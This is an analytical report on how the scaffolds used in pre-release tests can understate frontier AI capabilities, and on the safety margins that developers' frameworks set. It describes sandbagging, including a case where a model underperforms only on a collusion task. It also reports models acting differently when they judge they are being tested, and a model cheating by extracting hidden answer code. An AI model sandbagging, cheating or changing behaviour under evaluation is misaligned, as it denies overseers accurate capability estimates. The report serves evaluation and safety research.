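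Ramp, a business software company, compared native scaffolds with a generic one that had only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed the results for 13 models and found that those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose less performance in the generic scaffold. The index explained about 30% of the variation in that loss, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

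The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder score 42 and 41 on the index, but Terra lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. GPT-6 Luna, which scores only 21, also lost 9.8 points. Among the models that lost least, the two strongest, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, are both from Anthropic.

Other tests show a similar difference between developers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small base model. The models trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged about 20% when it worked in Codex but only 7.7% when it worked in OpenCode, barely above the 7.5% they scored before training. Opus 4.5 did equally well in Claude Code and OpenCode. The benchmark ran each agent model only once in OpenCode, so those scores are uncertain.

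| Model | Test | General scaffold | Native scaffold | Gain from native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% | 15 points |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | PostTrainBench | 7.7% | about 20% | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PostTrainBench | 14.9% | about 18% | 3 points |
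| Claude Opus 4.5 | PostTrainBench | 17.3% | 17.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ramp | 42.6% | 52.4% | 10 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Ramp | 60.6% | 70.4% | 10 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ramp | 73.0% | 73.4% | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ramp | 71.2% | 67.8% | −3 points |

The GPT-5.4 results from CAIS are the best support for the idea that stronger models depend less on the scaffold, because the three models share a developer and a generation. The full-size model led the smallest by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by fewer than 3 in Codex. Testers who used Terminus-2 would have badly underestimated what the smallest model could do.

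CAIS also reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. If Codex was the better scaffold for both models, the overhang shrank from 25 points to about 4 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so the measured jump was about 21 points larger than the deployed jump. The GPT-5 gap probably comes more from weaknesses in Terminus-2 than from strengths in Codex, since METR found no advantage for Codex over its own Triframe scaffold with the same model.

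Even so, Claude models can still score poorly in some scaffolds, as Opus 4.5 did at first in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. GPT-5.4, though a strong model, also had a large loss in the same evaluation scaffold.

### The dispute over a growing overhang

Some of these questions came up earlier in the replies to Gabriel Alfour's LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, described in the first section. When a commenter asked whether the overhang was growing, Alfour replied that it had grown in some ways, because companies were racing ahead, and shrunk in others, because people find the easiest improvements first. Alfour's main claim was that people consistently underestimate the overhang.

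A sceptical commenter asked for a concrete task that current models failed but could complete with, say, a better general scaffold. Alfour listed methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding, but named no task. Alfour argued that people would understand today's models much better in three years, as had happened with older models. The sceptic replied that the failures they saw, such as on difficult bugs in unfamiliar code, looked like a lack of intelligence. They added that elicitation often depends on detailed instructions for one task, and that whoever writes those instructions has done part of the work.

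One participant suggested testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier, with maximum elicitation, could match current ones. The answer depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 with a richer scaffold scored close to the newer GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold, though they were tested on different games. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the best public scaffold still scored well below Opus 4.5, which had only a command line.

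Alfour also claimed that Cursor and Claude Code were much better at coding mainly because of their scaffolding. A commenter pointed to METR's 2024 experiment, in which months of scaffold work achieved less than OpenAI's next round of post-training. Alfour replied that METR's business isn't building coding agents, and that Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason. Later experiments support the commenter, at least for accuracy on coding tests, where mini-SWE-agent roughly matches Claude Code. People may still prefer a full product because it is more convenient or gives them more control.

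Another commenter suggested that the overhang could grow as models improve. Current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, perhaps because it was deliberately hiding its abilities, and they might become gradually less effective before then. The commenter described the argument as new and didn't hold it strongly. It also applies to more than scaffold overhang, because an ordinary prebuilt scaffold might not reveal hidden abilities either.

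### Where the overhang is likely to shrink and where it may last

Training should shrink the overhang most on tasks that developers can grade automatically and give models to practise on in large numbers, such as coding and machine-learning engineering. Even on these tasks, the evaluation scaffold has to provide basic tools and suit the model.

Tasks that are hard to grade may have a larger overhang. The commenter who thought reinforcement learning had already brought out most easily accessible abilities made an exception for messy, real-world work. To be cautious, they suggested assuming that a model with better elicitation could do messy tasks as well as it does the tasks it trained on. Another commenter agreed that a rough bound like this could be useful, but did not accept that it could give the high assurance a safety case needs.

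One example in the discussion was a simulated vending business. A commenter guessed that people had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code as on the scaffolding for such experiments. They also quoted Anthropic's view that better scaffolding could fix many of the mistakes Claude made while running a small shop. Someone else replied that models may be worse at using a computer through its screen than at coding, so frequent errors there don't prove that a better scaffold would help.

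Dangerous abilities could fall into the same category. METR warned that these abilities may be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised GPT-4 for, which would leave more room for easy improvement. The commenter who doubted that the overall overhang was growing still found it plausible that much more elicitation could make models considerably more helpful to someone developing a biological weapon. Hacking may be different because a program can often check whether an attack worked, so developers can train models on it much as they do on coding.

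An overhang may also last at very large inference budgets. Reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model can do with the amount of computation it uses in training. The same commenter guessed that using vastly more could give users the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, though the cost would make this somewhat impractical. Scaffolds that organise many attempts or agents would be one way to use the extra computation.

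Better training can't replace information that a scaffold doesn't give the model. GPT-6 Astra was far stronger than earlier models at ARC-AGI-3, but it still did much better in a scaffold that kept the model's reasoning.

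## What pre-release evaluations can and cannot bring out

ARC Prize could publish two scores for GPT-6 Astra because it ran the model in two scaffolds. Safety testers often have time for only one thorough run, in a scaffold they pick soon after getting access to the model. Their conclusions about a dangerous ability depend partly on that choice.

### From first access to published result

Evaluators first decide what to test, and the industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common approaches. A relative assessment checks whether a new model scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability that experts think attackers lack, such as guiding novices through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people act out much of an attack with and without the model, and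 evaluators compare how often they succeed.

Relative assessments depend directly on the measured jump between models. The Forum recommends prompting all models the same way, which makes the comparison fair but can mislead if the shared scaffold suits the older model better. On the original CORE-Bench, for example, a relative assessment using the evaluation scaffold would have passed Opus 4.5 because it scored lower than Opus 4.1.

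METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what others could get from the model with moderate effort, without making the evaluators do all that work themselves. Evaluators split their tasks into a development set for tuning and a test set for the reported score. They should then give the model their highest-scoring scaffold, which must at least let it reason step by step, run commands, and keep working when a task outgrows its context.

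Next, the evaluators run the development set, read the failures, and sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let later failures stand |
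| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let it stand, after an honest attempt to fix such failures on the development set |

A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Spurious failures include software bugs, refusals on ethical grounds, and bad habits that an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct, especially if the agent always errs in the same direction. For example, always giving up too early is a spurious failure, but misjudging the budget in both directions is a real one. Tuning ends when the evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure and either all the other major types of failure or the five most important.

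These judgements can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 test runs, and the evaluators class 20 of the failures as spurious, 15 as trade-offs and 25 as real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 40% to 60%, and counting the trade-offs as well raises it to 75%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation uses the development set to pick a scaffold from options that include Claude Code, Codex and its own. It then runs every test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Staff check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. The runs could theoretically finish in a day, but repairs and human review usually extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

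Under the guidelines, evaluators explain in the final report why each unsuccessful run failed. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team later tries to improve on them. METR called these recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described.

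METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 included many of these checks. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. The model could use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but gained little beyond 5 million. In Codex, its time horizon was under an hour, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for that comparison. METR also relied on, but did not verify, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

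### How prebuilt scaffolds escape the process

METR's definition of a real failure doesn't account for prebuilt scaffolds. Under that definition, a failure can be real even if it comes from limited tools rather than a limited model, provided better tools would be "labor-intensive to create or identify". An evaluator with two weeks can't do that work, so the failure still counts as real. But a specialist firm may have done the same work a year earlier, and the failure could disappear the day that firm switches to the new model.

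Trade-offs pose a similar problem. The guidelines treat them separately because a fix for one type of task may worsen performance on another. A scaffold that handles only one type of task, such as XBOW's, avoids this compromise.

Evaluators also have little time. METR had 10 business days of access for two of its most recent evaluations of Anthropic's models, while Cursor's engineers describe spending weeks tuning one scaffold for one new model. A tester who tried four scaffolds in 10 days would have an average of two and a half days for each.

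Proprietary scaffolds are even harder to include in pre-release evaluations. METR won't run its private tasks on a hosting service that keeps the data, and this could also rule out commercial scaffolds that send their work through the seller's servers. The seller would also learn about an unreleased model. Confidentiality agreements could solve this, since developers already give some of these sellers early access for commercial reasons.

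Even a scaffold that anyone can download may perform poorly when evaluators are unfamiliar with it, as Codex may have in METR's tests. By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was giving outside evaluators a guide to setting up Codex. Such guidance should help evaluators use a developer's own scaffold, but not scaffolds built by independent firms.

METR treats its test results as a rough upper bound on practical ability because, in its experience, agents rarely do as well in real work as on its tests. This is a reason not to worry too much about weak evaluation scaffolds, since tests that are easier than real work might offset their effect. The argument is more convincing for running a business or a research project than for attacking software, where the test can be a real program with a real flaw.

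### What system cards and outside evaluators disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, gives fairly detailed budgets for some dangerous-capability tests, including the following three. In the RNA test, the model must design new sequences and predict how well given sequences perform. In the virus-shell test, it must predict whether modified shells of a harmless virus will assemble. In ExploitBench, it must write working attacks on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

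| Test | Limit per attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RNA design and prediction | 1 million tokens and 2 hours of tool use | 8 |
| The same, with reports from eight earlier attempts | 2 million tokens and 24 hours of tool use | 8 |
| Virus-shell prediction | 2 million tokens and 24 hours | 8 per condition |
| ExploitBench | 300 turns | 5 per flaw in each of two set-ups |

The RNA results suggest one way an overhang could grow. When Mythos 5.1 could read the reports from earlier attempts, it improved on every measure. Earlier models improved on most measures, but their scores for predicting all the sequences either barely changed or fell. A scaffold with a good memory could supply such reports automatically. However, the version of the test with reports also allowed more tokens and time, so the reports may not explain the whole gain.

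In one of the two ExploitBench set-ups, the model makes a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the scaffold prompts it to continue if it stops early. Comparing the two measures the effect of a very small scaffold change, and other tests could make the same comparison.

Anthropic ran several of the biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. According to the card, better scaffolds and prompts partly fix the weaknesses behind that conclusion, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". The card doesn't give a figure for how much the better scaffolds helped.

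A later exercise had the same difficulty. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that teams working with Claude Mythos 5.2 had significant practical problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model. Teams with better tools might have done better. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' failures, but doubts that this kind of test will reveal it in advance.

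Anthropic's assessment of whether a model can automate AI research depends less on test scaffolds. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on Anthropic's older automated tests, so the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied mostly on its own staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work. On CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing engineering problems, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations within the same token budget. Everyday use can correct a misleading score like this one, but not for weapons development, which nobody at Anthropic does in their daily work.

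Other developers disclose less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation, using the European Union's code of practice as its standard. Anthropic reported using scaffolds that reset and summarised the history in one hacking test, along with prompts it had revised after studying failures. OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but didn't specify in GPT-5's system card which tests used which. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds for hacking, machine-learning research and deception. Its machine-learning tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way.

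The comparison lists no elicitation work for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may have done some without describing it, but then readers can't judge whether a low score reflects the model or the test. The comparison also covers models that are now more than a year old.

Outside evaluators increasingly depend on what developers tell them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used three tests of its own but relied mainly on other evidence, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, all from Anthropic. The system card's account of METR's findings lists the three tests but not the scaffold. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from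 September 23, and METR (2026) published them on November 9, the day Anthropic announced the model. Scaffold changes in those 47 days could not have affected the result.

Reviewers sometimes have even less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the risk report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Even so, outside reviewers do disagree with developers in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

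### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a task once without cheating, at least one combination of scaffold, prompt and budget is enough for that task. A failure shows only that one combination didn't work on that occasion. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do in the best scaffold, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was probably true of its cyber results for GPT-5.

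Even with the scaffold fixed, a few failed attempts at a task are weak evidence that an agent can't do it. If an agent has probability p of success on each attempt, it fails six times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁶. That is 53% for p = 0.1 and still about 5% for p = 0.39, so six failures can't rule out a success rate of 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even at p = 0.1, an attacker who can recognise success and try 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Pooling results across many tasks gives a precise average, but it doesn't make the estimate for any one dangerous task much more certain.

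Successes can mislead too, if the agent cheats, has memorised the answer or guesses well. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
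|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. A different scaffold could therefore change the measured ability by making the model cheat less often, without changing its skill.

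### When elicitation can bound risk

Safety decisions often need an upper bound on risk, which a test score alone can't provide. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what else has to be true for a score to support such a bound. Evaluators choose a measure of harm, build a safer substitute task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the real danger. The elicitation has to stand in for one of two things, and each needs its own argument.

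Human-bounding elicitation estimates what a person could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. A red team plays the attacker and tries to get at least as much out of the model as real attackers would. The bound holds if the red team has more labour and skill than the attackers. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

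A prebuilt scaffold complicates that comparison because a lone attacker who downloads one gets the benefit of months of work by skilled engineers. Redwood Research accepts that no red team can match the whole open-source community, but points out that the red team can use the same published methods as the attackers. This reply holds for public scaffolds if the red team finds and runs them, but not for a commercial scaffold that attackers can rent or steal and the red team has never tried.

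The argument also holds only if the model and the tools around it stay the same. They don't, so Redwood recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds advance. This works only while the developer hosts the model and can still respond, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

Generalization-bounding elicitation deals with a different possibility, that something in real use will unlock behaviour the model didn't show in testing. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. One method is to prompt a version of the model that its developer has trained to help with everything. This gives a bound only if the evaluators have listed all the plausible reasons for underperformance, the training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely.

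The other method fine-tunes the model on tasks like those in the test. It works if a model that would sandbag on the test would also sandbag during this training, and if the training then removes the behaviour. In Redwood's example of how the first condition can fail, evaluators split 10 dangerous tasks evenly between training and test sets, and the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other models. If that task is in the test set, the model will keep sandbagging on it. The second condition can fail if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the humans might make them worse.

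Redwood judged that the models of its time could not sandbag in a targeted way, so prompting would be enough to bring out their abilities. That judgement is now out of date. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in Anthropic's behavioural audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The audits examined conduct, not ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1.

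### A four-way test of the overhang

Testers could measure the scaffold overhang by running the old and new models in both the evaluation scaffold and the leading existing ones. Both models would need the same tasks, budgets and scaffold versions. The testers would choose the best scaffold for each model on a development set and report its score on a separate test set, so that a lucky pick doesn't inflate the score. The four scores give the overhang for each model, the measured jump and the deployed jump.

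Scaffolds count tokens differently, so testers should use the model provider's billing records to set equal budgets. One set of runs can cover every budget. METR lets each run continue up to the highest limit, then calculates the score at each lower limit by counting runs unfinished at that point as failures.

Some months after release, the testers would repeat the exercise with the release-day version of each scaffold and with its latest version. They could also include commercial scaffolds that they could not use before release, if the sellers had kept the release-day versions. Any gain from a release-day version would have been part of the overhang at release, while any further gain from the latest version would have come from later work.

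The cost depends mainly on the number of runs. With METR's 170 tasks and six attempts at each, testing one model in one scaffold takes 1,020 runs, and testing two models in four scaffolds takes 8,160. If each run used 5 million tokens, 95% of them input, it would cost $48 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The first round would then cost about $390,000. The actual cost would probably be lower, because many of the tasks are short and a developer doesn't pay its own list prices. Using only 38 hard tasks would reduce the estimate to about $88,000.

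The larger version could also measure a change in the overhang more precisely, to within about 3 percentage points compared with 7 for the smaller version, if results vary between identical runs as much as they did in Liu and Han's experiment. Those margins don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which could be larger.

Staff time may be harder to find than money. The new model's half of the test amounts to four of METR's usual evaluations, each of which takes at least a week or two. The testers could run the old model before the new one arrives, which would also let them find faulty connections early.

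The test would still miss scaffolds that their owners keep secret, anything a skilled user builds for one particular target, and whatever fine-tuning could add. The overhang would look small if the model held back in every scaffold, because all its scores would be too low. It would also look small if the tasks were too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length.

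The test also works best where a program can grade the results, as it can for many hacking tasks. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and experts then had to grade the plans. Repeating the exercise for two models in four scaffolds each would take 40 pairs, if no one took part twice.

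## Capability thresholds, safety margins and re-testing

Developers use pre-release tests largely to decide which safeguards a model needs. The leading companies' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for instance, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by criminals or terrorists. Anthropic could release a model well below the threshold with lighter safeguards.

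### Where an overhang breaks the commitment

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 60% on a hacking test. Its new model scores 50% in the evaluation scaffold, so the developer follows its own rules and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. A security firm has been running its own scaffold for a year, and that scaffold adds 15 points. On release day, the firm has an agent that scores 65%, which is above the threshold, but the model has only the safeguards meant for models below it.

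In the notation of the first section, with T for the threshold, the commitment fails when:

C(N, E, b) < T ≤ B(N)

A model that passes the test still crosses the threshold, T, if its scaffold overhang is at least as large as the distance between its test score and T. To guard against this, the developer can set a safety margin, m, and strengthen its safeguards as soon as a test score reaches T − m. If m is at least as large as the overhang, any model that scores below T − m will stay below T in every scaffold that users have at the time. With a margin of 15 points, the developer in the example would have acted at 45%.

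Because an overhang can grow between models, a safety margin measured on the old model may be too small for the new one. On the original CORE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.1 had no overhang and Opus 4.5 had a large one, so a margin measured on Opus 4.1 would have been zero.

Real thresholds are usually descriptions, which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed one. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the "High" level for cybersecurity by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI decided that GPT-5 fell short of High. A week later, XBOW's agent was using GPT-5 to find and exploit flaws in real systems, which closely matches part of the definition. However, the agent had already done this with older models, and the definition also requires that the model remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Whether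 GPT-5 crossed the threshold in XBOW's scaffold is therefore a matter of judgement, and nobody has published a test that would settle it.

### Anthropic's rules before and after 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. A model with six times the effective compute of another performs as well as the other would have with six times the training computation.

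Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review from the same month, included on its web page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

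Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, required Anthropic to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", rather than meet a numerical requirement. A scaffold that already exists is hardly a surprising advance, so in principle this rule covered prebuilt scaffolds. "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. A free scaffold such as Hermes Agent clearly qualifies. A commercial one is harder to classify, because customers can pay to use it but building it may have taken custom infrastructure and confidential information.

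Testers also had to "consider the possible performance increase" from resources a realistic attacker would have, including scaffolding. The only elicitation work Anthropic required was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. A tester could arguably have met the rule by estimating what a better scaffold would add, without running one.

Anthropic was to run a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests relevant to the risks or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, which a footnote said included agent scaffolding. The second trigger could apply to a model already on sale whose weights had not changed. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. This version set no threshold for hacking and promised only continuing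 assessment, so a case like XBOW's would not have required stronger safeguards.

Version 3.0 replaced all of this in February 2026, a change that Anthropic (2026) said was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. The reports must present evidence about capabilities, including evaluations, but the policy no longer sets rules on scaffolds, elicitation or margin size. A better scaffold doesn't trigger a new analysis, though its effect would appear in the next scheduled report if Anthropic looked for it.

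Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair reason to avoid fixed tests, and not fixing them lets Anthropic adopt a better scaffold without amending the policy. It also leaves outsiders without a standard for judging whether the elicitation was good enough. The system card for Mythos 5.1 shows that Anthropic still does some elicitation, but the policy would allow it to do less.

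### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's framework has the strongest wording of any company's on this point. Its tests should approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, so testers should use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI always did this and had access to all the best scaffolds, the scaffold overhang would be zero. But the framework doesn't define "available", which could cover only scaffolds that OpenAI can download, or also those that a security company sells to approved customers.

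OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to take this uncertainty into account, though it doesn't specify a margin. It also promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The framework's examples of what requires testing include new frontier models, powerful new agents, and major changes to how people can use an existing model. These examples seem to concern OpenAI's own releases, so a new agent from another company might not lead OpenAI to re-test its models.

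One of OpenAI's thresholds, the Critical level for cybersecurity, already refers to a "tool-augmented model". Such a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach it, "with the right tools and access". This wording suits the problem well because it makes the agent, not the bare model, the thing to test. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said the company would update the framework.

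Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the margin described above. For each of its main thresholds, the company sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn if a model might reach the main one before the next full assessment. Testers should use "appropriate scaffolding" and extra computation to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". The company may test more often or move the alert threshold if rapid progress means its "safety buffer" no longer seems adequate.

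The buffer has no stated size, and Google DeepMind can move the alert threshold after a model reaches it if the company judges that the model is still far from the real danger. Full reassessments depend on changes to the model, such as meaningful new capabilities in a later version. A better outside scaffold would not count as such a change, although the company also monitors its models after release. The framework recognises that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the company's own testers, except in AI research, where Google DeepMind doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does.

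Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in each risk scenario. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. To work out what this requires, they must consider products already built on similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out that the new model will be used in the same way. Prebuilt scaffolds such as XBOW's, which was already running on similar models when GPT-5 came out, fit this description almost exactly.

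The code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but again sets no number. Signatories must update a model's risk report if changes in its use or its integration into other products seriously undermine their case for its safety. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

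| Framework | Scaffolds in testing | Margin | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Consider what realistic attackers would have | Headroom, no number | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rule | No rule | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The best presently available | Uncertainty taken into account, no number | New models, agents or conditions of use, and new elicitation methods "as needed" |
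| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Appropriate" to the threat | Alert threshold, no number | Material changes to the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Match likely misusers and known products | Must cover under-elicitation, no number | Material changes in the model or its use, and usually every six months |

Many other companies promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds accountability provisions in 12 companies' policies, but elicitation provisions in only seven of them.

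### Sizing a margin

A margin for scaffolds needs a unit. One candidate is compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would improve a model as much as the scaffold does. Let M(K) be a model trained with computation K. If scaffold P has a compute-equivalent gain of g over the evaluation scaffold E, then:

C(M(K), P, b) = C(M(gK), E, b)

Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They surveyed five kinds of improvement that developers or users can make after the main training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where a technique involved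 it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they were derived from published results without new experiments, and the models were far weaker than today's.

Suppose a model trained with computation K* would just reach the threshold in the evaluation scaffold, and users have a scaffold that improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. A model trained with a tenth of K* would then reach the threshold in the users' scaffold. To be safe without stronger safeguards, a new model therefore has to perform in the evaluation scaffold like one trained with less than a tenth of K*.

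The margin can also be expressed as time. If effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, a g-fold gain equals 12 × ln g ÷ ln r months of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress if training computation stays constant, and fewer if it grows. The second column of figures below uses an example from Anthropic in which computation and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold.

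| Compute-equivalent gain of the scaffold | Margin at sixfold growth | Margin at ninefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 13 months |
| 20 times | 20 months | 16 months |

A developer that keeps a tenfold margin has to introduce its stronger safeguards more than a year earlier than one with no margin. It needs that lead time to keep its commitment if the overhang is really that large, but most of it is unnecessary if the testers' scaffold is already nearly as good as anyone's. The coding experiments described earlier suggest that sound scaffolds often differ by only a few points, so a developer may be able to justify a much smaller margin by improving its evaluation scaffold.

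The margin also has to cover any other changes before the next test. If a developer scales up a model fourfold between full assessments, as Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for better scaffolds and other elicitation. According to the 2023 estimates, a single new technique could have produced a gain several times that size.

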